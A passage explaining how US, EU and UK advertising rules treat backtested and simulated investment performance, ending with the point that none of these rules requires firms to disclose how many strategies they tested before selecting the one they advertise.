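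The Commission's staff published further answers about the rule in March 2025 and January 2026. The January answers concern the fees that advisers deduct when they show net performance, and which disciplinary orders count as disqualifying (Allensworth, Porter and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Staff Issues Two New FAQs on Marketing Rule*). Neither changes the conditions for showing a backtest. Brokers have separate rules, and their self-regulatory body, FINRA, has proposed letting them show projections and target returns under similar conditions, but not backtests.

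The EU's rules, also in force since 2018, let investment firms show clients simulated past performance only if it is based on the actual past performance of the same investment, a nearly identical one, or the assets or index underlying it. Firms must prominently warn clients that the figures are simulated and that past performance is not a reliable guide to the future. The UK adopted the same conditions.

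None of these advertising rules expressly requires a firm to disclose how many strategies it tested before choosing the one it advertises. An investor who wants to correct for selection has to ask for that number and decide whether to believe the answer.
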